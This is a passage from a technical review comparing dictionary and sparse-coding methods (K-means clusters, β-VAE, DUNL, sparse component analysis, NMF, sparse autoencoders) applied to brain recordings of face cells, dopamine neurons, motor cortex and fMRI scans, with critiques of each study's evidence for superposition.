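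People also find dictionary directions easier to understand than single units, at least in artificial networks. Colin and colleagues ran the guessing game with 481 participants, using directions from an NMF-based method. With the control for categories, participants chose correctly 85.1% of the time for dictionary directions and 76.2% for single units in a ResNet50, and 81.5% and 77.1% in VGG16, an older network. The advantage grew in deeper layers, which is encouraging for using the method in late visual areas.

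### Results from the brain recordings

Klindt and colleagues then ran the same steps on three public datasets.

| Recording | What was recorded | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 449 sites in and around face areas | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
| Macaque face area AM | 159 neurons | 2,100 faces |
| Human visual cortex (fMRI) | Voxels in over 16 areas, eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 natural images per person |

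The 449 sites come from *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, by Vinken, Prince and colleagues. They found that the way a face cell responds to ordinary objects predicts how strongly it prefers faces, and argued that such cells belong to a general code for objects. K-means found clusters of faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters in these data. The automated game was easier for clusters than for single sites, and the margin was at least as large as in the artificial network.

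Klindt and colleagues also made the game harder by drawing its images from a narrower range around the middle of a direction's activity, so that the two choices differed less. Accuracy fell for both neurons and clusters but remained higher for clusters, so their advantage did not depend on a few extreme images. The same happened with the 159 neurons from area AM. That dataset contains only faces, so telling faces from objects could not help, and the result is harder to dismiss as a category effect.

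Klindt and colleagues also looked for pairs of neurons that make more sense together than apart. They standardized the activity of neurons a and b, added it, and calculated

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index. A positive value means that the sum is more interpretable than either neuron. In the artificial network most pairs had negative synergy, as expected if most combinations are arbitrary, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Pairs with correlated activity tended to do better, although some uncorrelated pairs also produced a very interpretable sum. The neurons that were most interpretable alone had the least to gain. Both macaque datasets showed the same pattern.

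Klindt and colleagues compared clusters with voxels in the fMRI data from one of the eight people. The clusters did better in every visual area. Early areas such as V1 tended to gain more when the game used colour, while areas selective for faces and bodies gained more when it used category labels. This pattern matches the usual account of the visual system, and scanner noise would be unlikely to produce it. Researchers have since trained SAEs on the same dataset.

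### The disagreement about face cells

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) had already drawn a different conclusion from the recordings from area AM. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, they argued that individual neurons there represent individual, meaningful properties of a face. If so, directions that combine several neurons should be little more interpretable than single neurons.

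Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images of faces, without neural data. A β-VAE is a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers to be independent of each other, with a strength set by β. Many of the numbers, called units, each controlled one recognizable feature of a face, such as its age, its hairstyle or whether it smiled. When 300 people chose a label for each unit from 17 options, 32% on average agreed on the same one, compared with 12% expected by chance.

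They then predicted each neuron's responses from the units and measured how much the prediction relied on a single unit. The β-VAE scored higher on this alignment measure than PCA, ICA, a face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces, and about as high as similarly sized subsets of the neurons themselves. Across 400 versions of the β-VAE, those that separated the properties of faces more cleanly also aligned better with the neurons (correlation 0.96).

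In a further control, Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of all 159. Alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline. This result bears directly on superposition, because the mixing should have had little effect on alignment if properties of faces were spread over the population with no regard for individual neurons.

Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the data with the same 400 models. They confirmed that cleaner models match the neurons better, but found that the K-means clusters matched the models better than the neurons did. Clusters that scored well in the guessing game also tended to correlate more strongly with a single unit of the β-VAE. This is some of their best evidence, because the β-VAE learned its units from images alone, so it is a check independent of the interpretability index.

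The two results are compatible. Higgins and colleagues showed that real neurons are better axes than random mixtures of neurons, while Klindt and colleagues showed that a mixture chosen to fit the data can be better than a neuron. A population whose neurons line up only roughly with properties of faces would produce both results.

Noise could also explain part of the clusters' advantage. The monkeys saw each face only three to five times, so the average responses are noisy, and combining neurons reduces the noise. Suppose four neurons respond only to age, and noise limits each one's correlation with the age unit to 0.4. If their noise is independent, their average would correlate at 0.66. This improvement would come from reducing noise, not from separating age from other attributes. Higgins and colleagues did find considerable redundancy among the neurons. But noise cannot be the whole explanation,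 since clusters also beat single units in the artificial network, which has no noise.

Neither side's evidence requires more features than neurons. The β-VAE found only 11 units, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that these do not fully describe a face. The handcrafted model used up to 50 dimensions, still far fewer than the 159 recorded neurons. Another account of these cells, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* describes, also uses a limited set of dimensions for the shape and texture of a face. Each cell responds to a weighted sum of them:

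r = c · f + c₀

where f lists the face's measurements, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Cells with different axes then cover the space together, and no cell needs to correspond to a nameable property. As in the earlier case of two features rotated by 45 degrees, such a code can make neurons look mixed without superposition. The disagreement between Higgins and Klindt is therefore mainly about which axes describe the face space best.

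Follow-up work in humans also supports Higgins and colleagues. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, found that most dimensions of a similar model were interpretable and that together they predicted fMRI responses well. Because each voxel pools many neurons, these results cannot establish what single neurons do.

Newer recordings raise a problem for both analyses. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, published in 2026, reports that face cells first respond to a face along the same axis they use for objects, then switch to a face-specific axis about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. The AM dataset contains only total spike counts between 50 and 350 milliseconds, which combine the two codes. A neuron could therefore look mixed because it used the two codes in succession,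 and no dictionary fitted to the total counts could separate them.

### Transfer between people and scan sessions

If different brains represent the same features but mix them differently, the features should match across brains better than individual units do. Klindt and colleagues tested this prediction on the fMRI data by comparing different people's responses to 1,000 images. They also compared two scan sessions from the same people, using 88 images shown in both. In both tests, the activity of clusters matched better than the activity of voxels.

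*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) has since made the prediction more precise through a theoretical analysis. It considers two systems that encode the same n features in m neurons through unrelated random mixtures. When m is much smaller than n, the analysis shows that standard measures of similarity between the two systems are about m/n. With 2,000 features and 100 neurons, the measured similarity would be about 0.05 even though the features are identical. Recovering the features with an SAE raises the score. The better match between clusters in the fMRI data fits this theory.

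However, the way Klindt and colleagues transferred the clusters favours a good match. They kept the first brain's image groups and calculated new centroids by averaging the second brain's responses to the images in each group. They could not apply a direction from one brain to another because the voxels differ. They do not describe testing the match on a separate set of images.

The problem is easiest to see if the second brain's data are pure noise. For a group of four images, the average of the four unrelated response patterns has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each of them, because each makes up a quarter of it, and about 0 with the pattern for any other image. The new centroid is therefore most active for the same four images as the old one, and the cluster appears to transfer even though the two brains' data have nothing in common. The effect is weaker for larger groups, with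 a similarity of about 0.2 for 25 images. Calculating the centroids from half of the shared images and comparing activity on the other half would remove the effect.

Some of the transfer is probably real. Klindt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in V1, the similarities between responses to different images stay stable across sessions even as individual responses drift. Clusters depend on those similarities, so they should be more stable than voxels. They should also be less noisy, because each combines many voxels. Neither explanation depends on the brain using superposition.

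### From interpretable clusters to superposition

The evidence from Klindt and colleagues is stronger as a whole than any one of these tests suggests. The same result appeared in an artificial network, two sets of monkey recordings and human scans, with several measures of similarity and at every level of difficulty. When they moved step by step from one centroid to another in the artificial network, interpretability dropped sharply in between, so the centroids were not arbitrary directions. When they varied the SAE's sparsity, the index rose and fell much as the recovery of known features had in earlier simulations. These results are roughly what one would expect if superposition is common in the visual cortex.

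But clustering could produce most of it without superposition. For example, a population might have one neuron that responds only to red things and another that responds only to round things. If half of all images are red and half are round, independently, the red neuron's top images are all red, but only half are round. Any two of them match on colour, and they match on shape half the time, so their average similarity is 0.75. Adding the two neurons' responses selects images that are both red and round, which have a similarity of 1. The pair therefore has a synergy of 0.25, and a cluster of red round objects scores higher on the index than either neuron. Yet each neuron represents exactly one feature, and the combination merges two features that a good dictionary should keep separate.

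Interpretability drops between centroids for a similar reason. The images nearest the midpoint between a cluster of dog images and one of truck images are likely to include both dogs and trucks, whatever the neurons represent.

Superposition also requires more features than neurons, but the main comparison in the artificial network used only 256 clusters for 256 units. Klindt and colleagues also tried 512 clusters, and the average index stayed about the same. This might suggest at least 512 interpretable directions in a 256-dimensional space, but clusters can outnumber features. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination could form its own cluster of similar images, yet ten neurons could represent them all. For the 449 macaque sites, using more clusters than sites would leave about three images per cluster, fewer than the five that the index needs.

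SAEs avoid part of this problem because several latents can be active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored SAE latents in newer AI models by the similarity of the images that activate them, and found that larger dictionaries had more high-scoring latents. This is closer to what superposition predicts than the flat result for K-means, although the score, like the index, is biased toward groups of similar images.

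As a control, Klindt and colleagues repeated the network analysis on an untrained network with random weights and found that clusters were already more interpretable than units. A random network has not learned any features, so it cannot have packed learned features into too few units. The gap must come from the images and the network's architecture. Training did change what the clusters and units captured, with category labels replacing colour as the best predictor of their activity.

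Other work has found the same weakness in measures of interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues' improved score was well above chance for an untrained ResNet50. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for the type of network behind language models. Klindt and colleagues ran their control only on artificial networks. A brain has no untrained version, but researchers could feed the monkeys' images to a random network, sample 159 or 449 of its units, add realistic noise, and measure the gap that appears. The gains for category labels in the face and body areas would be the hardest for a random network to reproduce, so they are the most promising part of the brain results.

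Neurons can also look less interpretable than they are. *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* (Bardon) describes evidence that face neurons respond to visual features rather than to the category of faces. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe (2024) found that objects that unexpectedly excite body-selective neurons in macaques have parts resembling macaque body parts. If the index's similarity measure missed this resemblance, the index would score such a neuron as mixed, even though the neuron may be responding to a single shape.

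No one appears to have published a replication of the K-means analyses on other cortical recordings. The closest later test, Zhou and Klindt's comparison of two macaques, was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues, including Klindt, consider it an open question whether their results on superposition apply to biological recordings.

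## Sparse components in time: dopamine, sensory and motor recordings

Total spike counts, like those from face area AM, merge signals that follow each other. Two methods for neural recordings instead rely mainly on timing to separate signals. Deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL) looks for brief events that each set off a response of a characteristic shape. Sparse component analysis (SCA) looks for patterns across neurons that are active during only part of a task. Both have separated signals that simpler analyses leave mixed, but they have done so with between one and a few dozen latents, whereas an SAE for a language model may have millions.

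### How DUNL models a response

Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, presented DUNL as a way to break down the activity of a single neuron on a single trial. The journal *Neuron* published the final version in 2025. The model gives the neuron's expected activity at time t as

μ(t) = g(a + (h₁ ∗ x₁)(t) + (h₂ ∗ x₂)(t) + …)

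Here a is the neuron's baseline. Each h is a kernel, the typical shape of the response to one type of event. Each x is a sparse code, a time series that gives the strength of the response when that type of event occurs and is zero otherwise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which places a copy of the kernel at each event, scales it by the strength and adds up the copies. The function g converts the sum into a quantity that suits the data, such as a nonnegative firing rate.

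Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a kernel that adds 8, 4 and 2 over three time bins. An event of strength 1 occurs in bin 1 and another of strength 0.5 in bin 2. Leaving g aside, the activity is:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Response to first event | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Response to second event | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 9 | 6 |

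Counting spikes in bins 2 to 4 would attribute part of the response to the first event to the second. DUNL has to infer the kernel, the event times and the strengths from noisy totals. It models spikes as Poisson or binomial, which avoids the bias of squared error towards neurons that fire often, and calcium signals as Gaussian. A sparsity penalty limits the number of events. Researchers can supply the event times, so DUNL learns only the kernels and strengths, and can make all neurons share the same kernels.

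### Turning an algorithm into a network

Classical sparse coding algorithms estimate the code, which is the strength of each pattern in the data, in repeated steps. At each step they predict the data from the current code, measure how well each pattern matches the remaining error, adjust the strengths, and set small or negative ones to zero. Algorithm unrolling turns a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a neural network.

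In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, A and B both had a strength of 4, and a one-pass encoder identified them correctly but estimated each at 2. Repeating the step, with no sparsity penalty, raises both estimates to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, while C stays at zero. The network thus recovers most of the accuracy that an ordinary SAE gives up for speed, but it needs many more layers.

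Every layer of DUNL's encoder uses the same kernels as its decoder, so training adjusts a single set of weights. Each weight is the height of one kernel at one delay after an event. An ordinary SAE learns separate encoder and decoder weights, and its encoder weights aren't defined in this way.

This meaning holds only within the model, since a kernel could still blend two biological signals or describe an artefact. In the 2025 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba, one of DUNL's developers, groups DUNL with SAEs because both typically need a person to label the components they extract. Ba leaves open whether those components are the true ones.

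### What DUNL needs to know in advance

DUNL can build a large dictionary from very few learned values because a kernel can start at any time. In one simulation, a neuron responded to two types of event, each with its own 400-millisecond kernel, and Tolooshams and colleagues counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins, so each kernel has 16 values. A four-second trial would have 160 bins, and each kernel could start in 145 of them, giving 290 patterns. The dictionary is overcomplete for such a trial, but training has to estimate only 32 values, compared with 220,000 in the earlier example of 2,000 patterns across 110 neurons.

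DUNL detected 80.2% of the simulated events to within two bins when trained on 25 trials, and 80.7% when trained on 1,600. Since more data barely helped, noise in each trial probably limited detection more than poorly estimated kernels did.

A larger simulation had 1,000 neurons and five types of event at random times. DUNL recovered all five kernels from 100 trials, even though some responses overlapped. When Tolooshams and colleagues set DUNL to learn more than five, some kernels became near-duplicates, which can indicate that the number is too high. SCA and LFADS, a deep network that infers latents from single trials, both failed on the same data. However, the data followed DUNL's own model, and SCA is designed to find differences in which neurons are active, not in the shape of a response over time.

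The amount of information that Tolooshams and colleagues supplied varied between the real recordings:

| Recording | Event times | Kernels requested |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons, spikes | Supplied | One for the cue, two for the reward |
| Dopamine neurons, calcium | Supplied | One for the cue, three for the reward |
| Touch neurons in the thalamus | Inferred | One for all neurons |
| Olfactory cortex | Supplied | One per neuron |
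| Dopamine axons in the striatum | Inferred | One per optical fibre |

### Salience and value in dopamine neurons

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Some researchers have proposed that these neurons respond to a reward in two overlapping parts: an early part that signals salience (that something noticeable has happened) and a later part that signals the reward's value. Only the later part would match the error signal that reinforcement learning algorithms learn from. Most studies average over both parts or choose a time window by hand to exclude the early one.

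Tolooshams and colleagues applied DUNL to spikes from 40 dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of liquid reward, either without warning or 1.5 seconds after an odour. The odour predicted when the reward would come but not how large it would be. They gave DUNL the times of the odours and rewards, but not the reward amounts.

The strength of one reward kernel hardly changed with the reward amount, while the strength of the other increased. The second kernel's strength was a better measure of the amount than the neuron's firing rate over the 600 milliseconds after the reward. The advantage was clear for unexpected rewards (p = 0.00006) and borderline for expected ones (p = 0.05). Excluding roughly the first 125 to 150 milliseconds improved the firing-rate measure, but DUNL still did better. Adding the two strengths gave no further information about the amount,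 so the early component seems to contain little information about value.

DUNL also produced the separation when each neuron had its own kernels and when it used less than 8% of the data. PCA, NMF, LFADS and a regression with preset response shapes did not produce it from the same 600-millisecond windows. NMF found fairly similar shapes, but its strengths could not be negative, so it missed the dips in firing that DUNL captured.

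The result gives good support to the two-part account, because the model did not require one component to be independent of reward size. But Tolooshams and colleagues chose two reward kernels with that account in mind, so the analysis did not search for the number of signals. The result also links the later component more firmly to value than to prediction error, because the mice could not predict the amount of reward from the odour.

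Salience and value separated less clearly in calcium imaging of 56 dopamine neurons. The fluorescence was still falling from the response to the odour when the reward arrived three seconds later. Many neurons showed no obvious early salience response, perhaps because this leftover signal hid it. The calcium sensor also brightens faster than it fades, so Tolooshams and colleagues used separate kernels for increases and decreases in value. The sum of all the reward components predicted the reward amount better than the average fluorescence over four seconds, but the value component alone did not. DUNL's advantage here came mostly from removing the odour response and noise, which is useful but is weaker evidence that it can separate salience from value.

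### Touch, smell and the striatum

The thalamus recordings are a rare case of real data with known events against which DUNL's detections can be checked. In anaesthetized rats, a device moved a whisker 16 times per trial, once every 125 milliseconds, while electrodes recorded from the part of the thalamus that relays touch. DUNL inferred the movements from the spikes alone, using one kernel for all the neurons and allowing up to 18 events per trial. It detected the movements significantly better than an algorithm that looks for peaks in smoothed activity. The kernel's shape suggested that the neurons follow the whisker's velocity.

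Detection worked best with group sparsity, which encourages events to occur at the same time in every neuron. One neuron may by chance not respond to a movement, but the others can still show when it happened. With 16 events, DUNL explained 16.1% of the variance in the spike counts, compared with 14.7% for a regression that was given the true times and could vary the strength of each response. Both percentages are low because spike counts in five-millisecond bins are noisy. DUNL's small lead may come partly from shifting events to fit each trial's noise, so the detection result is better evidence.

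Tolooshams and colleagues recorded 770 neurons in the olfactory cortex of mice that received 50-millisecond pulses of odour at random times, much as in a natural plume. They gave DUNL the pulse times and used it to learn one kernel per neuron. The kernels formed four groups. Neurons in three groups increased their firing with different time courses, and those in the fourth were inhibited. Using three or five groups gave similar results, so four is probably a convenient division rather than a count of cell types. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* uses almost the same set-up, with 100 unrolled steps. Because the event times are known and there is only one kernel per neuron, the sparse code isn't needed to detect events, and DUNL acts as a flexible regression that learns each neuron's response shape and the strength of each response.

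Recordings from the striatum, a deep brain region that receives dopamine, were harder to analyse because the session had no trials and DUNL had no event times. Several optical fibres recorded calcium in dopamine axons while a mouse explored objects in a box for 90 minutes. With one kernel per fibre, the kernels were wider in the ventral (lower) striatum than in the dorsal (upper) striatum, as earlier structured experiments had found. A control fibre that did not record brain activity produced almost no kernel.

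In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, presented at the Cosyne conference, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) described DUNL as a convolutional SAE and drew a direct parallel with interpreting language models. They hypothesised that dopamine axons in the ventral striatum signal only value, while those in the dorsal striatum also signal events such as movement and threat. They compared models with different numbers of kernels and levels of sparsity, as researchers do with SAEs. The most stable model had one kernel for ventral axons and two for dorsal axons.

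This fits the hypothesis, but two response shapes need not mean two kinds of information. DUNL would also need two kernels if a single signal sometimes produced a short response and sometimes a long one. Movement or blood flow could also explain one of the shapes. The abstract does not report what the mouse was doing when each dorsal kernel was active. A more direct test would be to match the events to video and check whether one kernel follows movement and the other follows reward.

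Ba describes neurons that encode several concepts as holding them "in superposition", but the parallel with language models is limited. In the dopamine recordings, two responses overlap in time within one neuron, and their different shapes help to separate them. An SAE for a language model usually decomposes the activity at each token separately, so it can use only the pattern across units. That separation is harder, and DUNL's success does not show that it works.

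### Sparse component analysis

SCA again looks for patterns across neurons, but it uses time differently. *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) starts from the idea that the brain reuses computations flexibly. An animal can prepare a movement for a long or a short time, or cancel it, so activity related to preparation and to movement should not always occur together.

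The method is a linear autoencoder. With x(t) for the activity of all neurons at time t, it computes

z(t) = Wx(t) + c

x̂(t) = Dz(t) + b

and minimises, over all times,

Σ w(t)‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + λ₁ Σ (|z₁(t)| + |z₂(t)| + …) + λ₂‖DᵀD − I‖²

The first term measures reconstruction error. Its weights w(t) are usually larger when the population is quiet, which stops vigorous movement from dominating the fit. The second term is the L1 penalty from ordinary SAEs. The third term grows as the patterns in D become less perpendicular to one another. Each pattern has a fixed length of 1. SCA has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. It also uses fewer latents than there are neurons, for instance eight for a reaching task and 50 for 586 neurons in a cycling task.

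PCA chooses its axes by variance, while SCA chooses them by sparsity. If two latents are rotated together and their patterns are rotated to match, the reconstruction stays the same, so reconstruction error cannot identify the right axes. The L1 penalty can identify them because it sums the latents' absolute strengths, which changes with rotation. When only one latent is active, at strength 1, the sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents have a strength of about 0.71, and the sum is 1.41.

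The penalty favours the correct axes only if the latents are active at sufficiently different times. Suppose two latents are each active for 100 milliseconds at strength 1 and overlap for τ milliseconds. On the correct axes, the penalty adds up to 200. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, one axis captures what the two have in common and the other their difference, and the penalty is

√2 × (200 − τ)

This falls below 200 when τ exceeds about 59 milliseconds, and SCA would then select the rotated axes. Zimnik and colleagues consider this limit acceptable, because two processes that nearly always occur together may not count as distinct until an experiment separates them.

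In the blog post *Sparse component analysis*, which includes a simplified version of the code, Musacchio (2026) tried the rotation on two partly overlapping simulated processes. PCA found the right plane, but its axes had an average correlation of 0.63 with the true processes. Rotating the axes to minimise total activity raised this to 0.85.

### Reaching movements

Zimnik and colleagues first tested SCA on recordings from monkey motor cortex. A monkey saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached for the target, held its hand there and then returned to the start. Earlier work had established that preparation and movement involve different patterns of activity across neurons, although most individual neurons take part in both.

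SCA was given no information about the stages of the task, but each of its eight latents was active mainly during preparation, movement or holding a posture. More than 60% of each latent's variation across reach directions occurred in one stage, while PCA's components mixed the stages. The two methods explained almost the same share of neural activity and predicted held-out neurons and conditions equally well.

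Zimnik and colleagues used a supervised method, given the correct boundaries between preparation, movement and posture, as a reference. They then tried to rebuild each SCA latent from the reference components of a single stage. This explained 93% of the latent's variance on average, compared with 79% for PCA and 72% for randomly rotated PCA components. SCA also did better than a version of the supervised method that treated movement and posture as one stage, which researchers might have used before they knew about the separate posture signals. Demixed PCA, which uses labels for experimental conditions, separated reach directions but mixed the stages. SCA therefore adds little when researchers already know the right stages, but it can reveal a stage they have left out.

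Comparisons with other unsupervised methods show that separating the stages requires sparsity in time rather than across neurons. Ordinary PCA and factor analysis left the stages mixed, as did sparse PCA, which limits how many neurons contribute to each component. Three other methods that, like SCA, tend to make components sparse in time did much better. On a score for how strongly each component concentrated in one stage, SCA and NMF both reached 1.30, PCA followed by a varimax rotation reached 1.12, and ICA reached 1.05. NMF explained much less of the activity, because it cannot represent changes in both directions. Zimnik and colleagues include the PCA-and-varimax method in their software as a fast approximation to SCA. Much of the improvement therefore comes from favoring activity that is concentrated in time, which older methods can also do.

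A sparsity penalty might create separate stages where none exist. To check this, the researchers fitted SCA to the waiting period alone, when preparatory activity is fairly steady. SCA's latents did not divide this period into early, middle and late parts any more than PCA's did.

The orthogonality penalty mattered for the same reason. When the researchers removed it and used too many latents, SCA split outward and return reaches into largely separate sets of latents. This split was misleading, because an independent measure of the overlap between the two kinds of activity gave 0.43, where 1 means identical dimensions. ICA and NMF also split signals too finely when they had many components. With the penalty, SCA's extra latents mostly captured noise.

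How much the two reaches share still depends on the number of latents. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, Joshua Glaser, a senior author of the study, says the brain uses the same mechanism for reaching out and returning. The fit with eight latents supports this. With 24 latents, the reaches shared only some movement latents, which agrees better with the overlap of 0.43. The return reaches were slower, so partial reuse is a more accurate description.

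### Cycling, mating worms and an artificial network

Zimnik and colleagues applied the same method to four other datasets:

| Recording | What the latents separated |
|---|---|
| Monkeys cycling with one arm | Preparation, steady cycling, posture and stopping |
| Monkeys cycling with one or both arms | Left-arm and right-arm movement |
| Male worms mating | Individual behaviours, such as turning and copulation |
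| Artificial network trained on 15 tasks | The relevant stimulus, the decision and the timing of the output |

In one-armed cycling, the stopping latents became active about half a second before the movement ended. The same latents appeared in four-cycle and seven-cycle movements, with a longer stretch of steady cycling in the seven-cycle movements. Researchers had not previously established these categories for cycling. The experiment could not distinguish whether the stopping latents reflected preparation to stop or the act of stopping.

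In the two-armed task, most neurons responded to movements of either arm, but most latents were specific to one arm. Both sets of arm-specific latents were active when the monkey used both arms, but the two movements did not combine as a simple sum. Total variation was smaller than the single-arm movements would predict if added together, and a few latents were active only when both arms moved. A linear dictionary can describe such an interaction only by adding latents like these, which look like separate features.

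The worm data can be checked against known biology, because *C. elegans* has the same identifiable neurons in every animal and earlier studies had linked many of them to particular mating behaviours. SCA's latent for turning relied heavily on a neuron called PVV, which drives turning. Across eight worms, the average correlation between a latent and its most closely related behaviour was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA. The agreement with the neurons' known roles makes the latents more credible, though the worm is an easier case than the monkey cortex because many of these neurons are already specialised.

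The artificial network had learned 15 small tasks, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. A previous analysis of its dynamics had shown that it reused a limited set of computations. Individual units took part in many of these computations, but SCA produced separate latents for the stimulus, the decision and the moment to respond. This test is the closest to AI interpretability, although the network is far smaller and simpler than a language model.

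Zimnik and colleagues also built a nonlinear version, which they describe as a sparse autoencoder with added orthogonality penalties. On the one-armed cycling data, it explained over 70% of held-out activity with 10 latents, whereas linear SCA needed 40. It also predicted held-out activity better than an autoencoder of the same design without the sparsity and orthogonality penalties, especially with many latents. Orthogonality had little effect on accuracy, so they attribute the gain mainly to sparsity, which seems to reduce overfitting. This is some of the best evidence for sparsity in these studies because it does not depend on interpreting the latents.

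Other researchers have started to use the method for exploration. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) first used a supervised analysis to test whether motor cortex reuses sets of dimensions across different movements. That analysis required them to guess which skills were relevant at each moment and could not show how the latents changed over time, so they added SCA to address both problems.

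### Sparse dynamics

Decomposed linear dynamical systems apply sparsity to the way activity changes instead of to the activity itself. Their dictionary contains matrices F₁, F₂ and so on, each of which describes one simple kind of change, such as a rotation or a decay. The next state of the latents is approximately

z(t + 1) = (c₁(t)F₁ + c₂(t)F₂ + …) z(t)

and only a few of the coefficients c are non-zero at any moment. This could suit steady cycling, where the latents are active throughout and so are not sparse in time, but a single rotation might describe how they change. The dictionary elements are then rules of change, which makes them harder to compare with the latents of an SAE.

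### Which kind of sparsity the results support

The results from DUNL and SCA support sparsity as a way to choose among descriptions that fit the data equally well, but offer much less support for overcomplete dictionaries. SCA uses fewer latents than neurons and penalises the overlap that superposition would produce between patterns. In the monkey and worm recordings, as in the earlier case of two rotated features, choosing better axes was enough. Zimnik and colleagues do not expect SCA to be very useful where activity follows a sparse code with more patterns than inputs.

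An overcomplete dictionary could undo some of SCA's success. Suppose preparation and movement have perpendicular patterns and are briefly active together, each at strength 1. Two latents, one for each, would add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single latent whose pattern points halfway between theirs would reproduce the same activity and add only 1.41. In an SAE with spare latents, the L1 penalty therefore favors a latent for "preparation and movement", even though the brain may have only two processes. SCA's orthogonality penalty discourages this, but researchers cannot simply add that penalty to an SAE with more latents than dimensions, because the latents' patterns cannot all be perpendicular.

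The experiments also helped to make the activity sparse. The reaching task had a random delay between target and movement, and the two-armed task included movements of each arm alone, which separated processes that might otherwise have occurred together. Researchers often gave DUNL the event times, and they always either chose the number of kernels or compared several options. Its least certain result came from the striatum of a freely moving mouse, where it had the least information. That setting is also the most similar to a language model processing ordinary text, in which nobody has arranged for one feature to appear without another.

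The network trained on 15 tasks would be a good place to compare SCA directly with an overcomplete SAE, because researchers could record as much noise-free activity as they liked and fit both methods to it. They could then switch off each latent and see which tasks the network could no longer do. If the SAE's extra latents each disrupted a distinct part of a task, they would probably reflect computations that SCA had missed. If several disrupted the same part, the SAE would more likely have split one computation into pieces.

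## Sparse autoencoders trained on fMRI responses to natural images

The dopamine and motor studies used a few dozen latents at most. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky et al., 2025) trained much larger SAEs on brain scans of people looking at photographs. Some had four times as many latents as voxels, and AI models labelled the patterns they learned. When every method used only real scans, the SAEs matched more than twice as many visual concepts as any alternative. When the researchers added about 120,000 responses predicted by an artificial neural network, ICA matched almost as many concepts as the SAEs.

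### The Natural Scenes Dataset

The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Klindt and colleagues also used for their fMRI clusters. Its eight participants each viewed up to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026) explain in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* that each photograph appeared three times, for three seconds each time, while the participant looked at the centre of the screen and reported whether they had seen the picture before. About 1,000 of the photographs were the same for everyone. Only four participants completed every session. The version of the dataset that Wasserman and colleagues used has about 40,000 voxels per person.

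All the photographs come from COCO, a public collection built around 80 kinds of everyday object. These include ties, toothbrushes, toilets, frisbees, surfboards and tennis rackets, so the participants saw these objects far more often than they would have in a random sample of daily life.

### What older decompositions found in the same scans

Each voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to the US science agency NSF, and the response of a small group can get lost among the rest. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, tried to separate such groups with NMF. They took responses from the ventral visual pathway, which supports recognition, and arranged them in a matrix X with one row per image and one column per voxel. They then approximated it as

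X ≈ WH

where W holds the strength of each component for each image, H holds the weight of each component in each voxel, and neither contains negative numbers. Suppose a voxel has a weight of 3 on a food component and 1 on a face component. A pizza that activates the food component at strength 2 produces a response of 6, a portrait that activates the face component at strength 2 produces a response of 2, and a photograph containing both produces 8.

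Each person's data gave about 20 components, five of which recurred across people. Four of these responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, one each, as decades of earlier work would predict. The fifth responded to food, which nobody had established as a major category in this part of the brain. The food component's response correlated at 0.53 with people's ratings of how prominent food was in each picture, while the average response of the voxels with the most weight on it correlated at only 0.41. Separating mixed signals therefore improved the correlation for food but not for faces, probably because face-selective neurons share their voxels less with neurons selective for other things.

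Khosla and colleagues tested whether the photographs alone could have produced the food component. They reran NMF on equal numbers of pictures from nine categories, including giraffes, clocks and airplanes, and obtained strongly selective components only for faces and food. The food component also appeared in a separate dataset, but not in the responses of early visual areas to the original photographs. They found the five components in four people, then preregistered the analysis before repeating it in the other four. In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified two food-selective regions in the same eight-person dataset.

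Van Dyck and colleagues later applied NMF to one region at a time. They repeated each decomposition 100 times from different starting points and kept only the dimensions that also appeared in all four people who had completed the experiment. This left 8 to 20 dimensions per region, and even the most category-selective voxels reflected several of them. Older methods had therefore divided these regions more finely than one category each before anyone tried SAEs on these scans.

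### How BrainExplore labels a pattern

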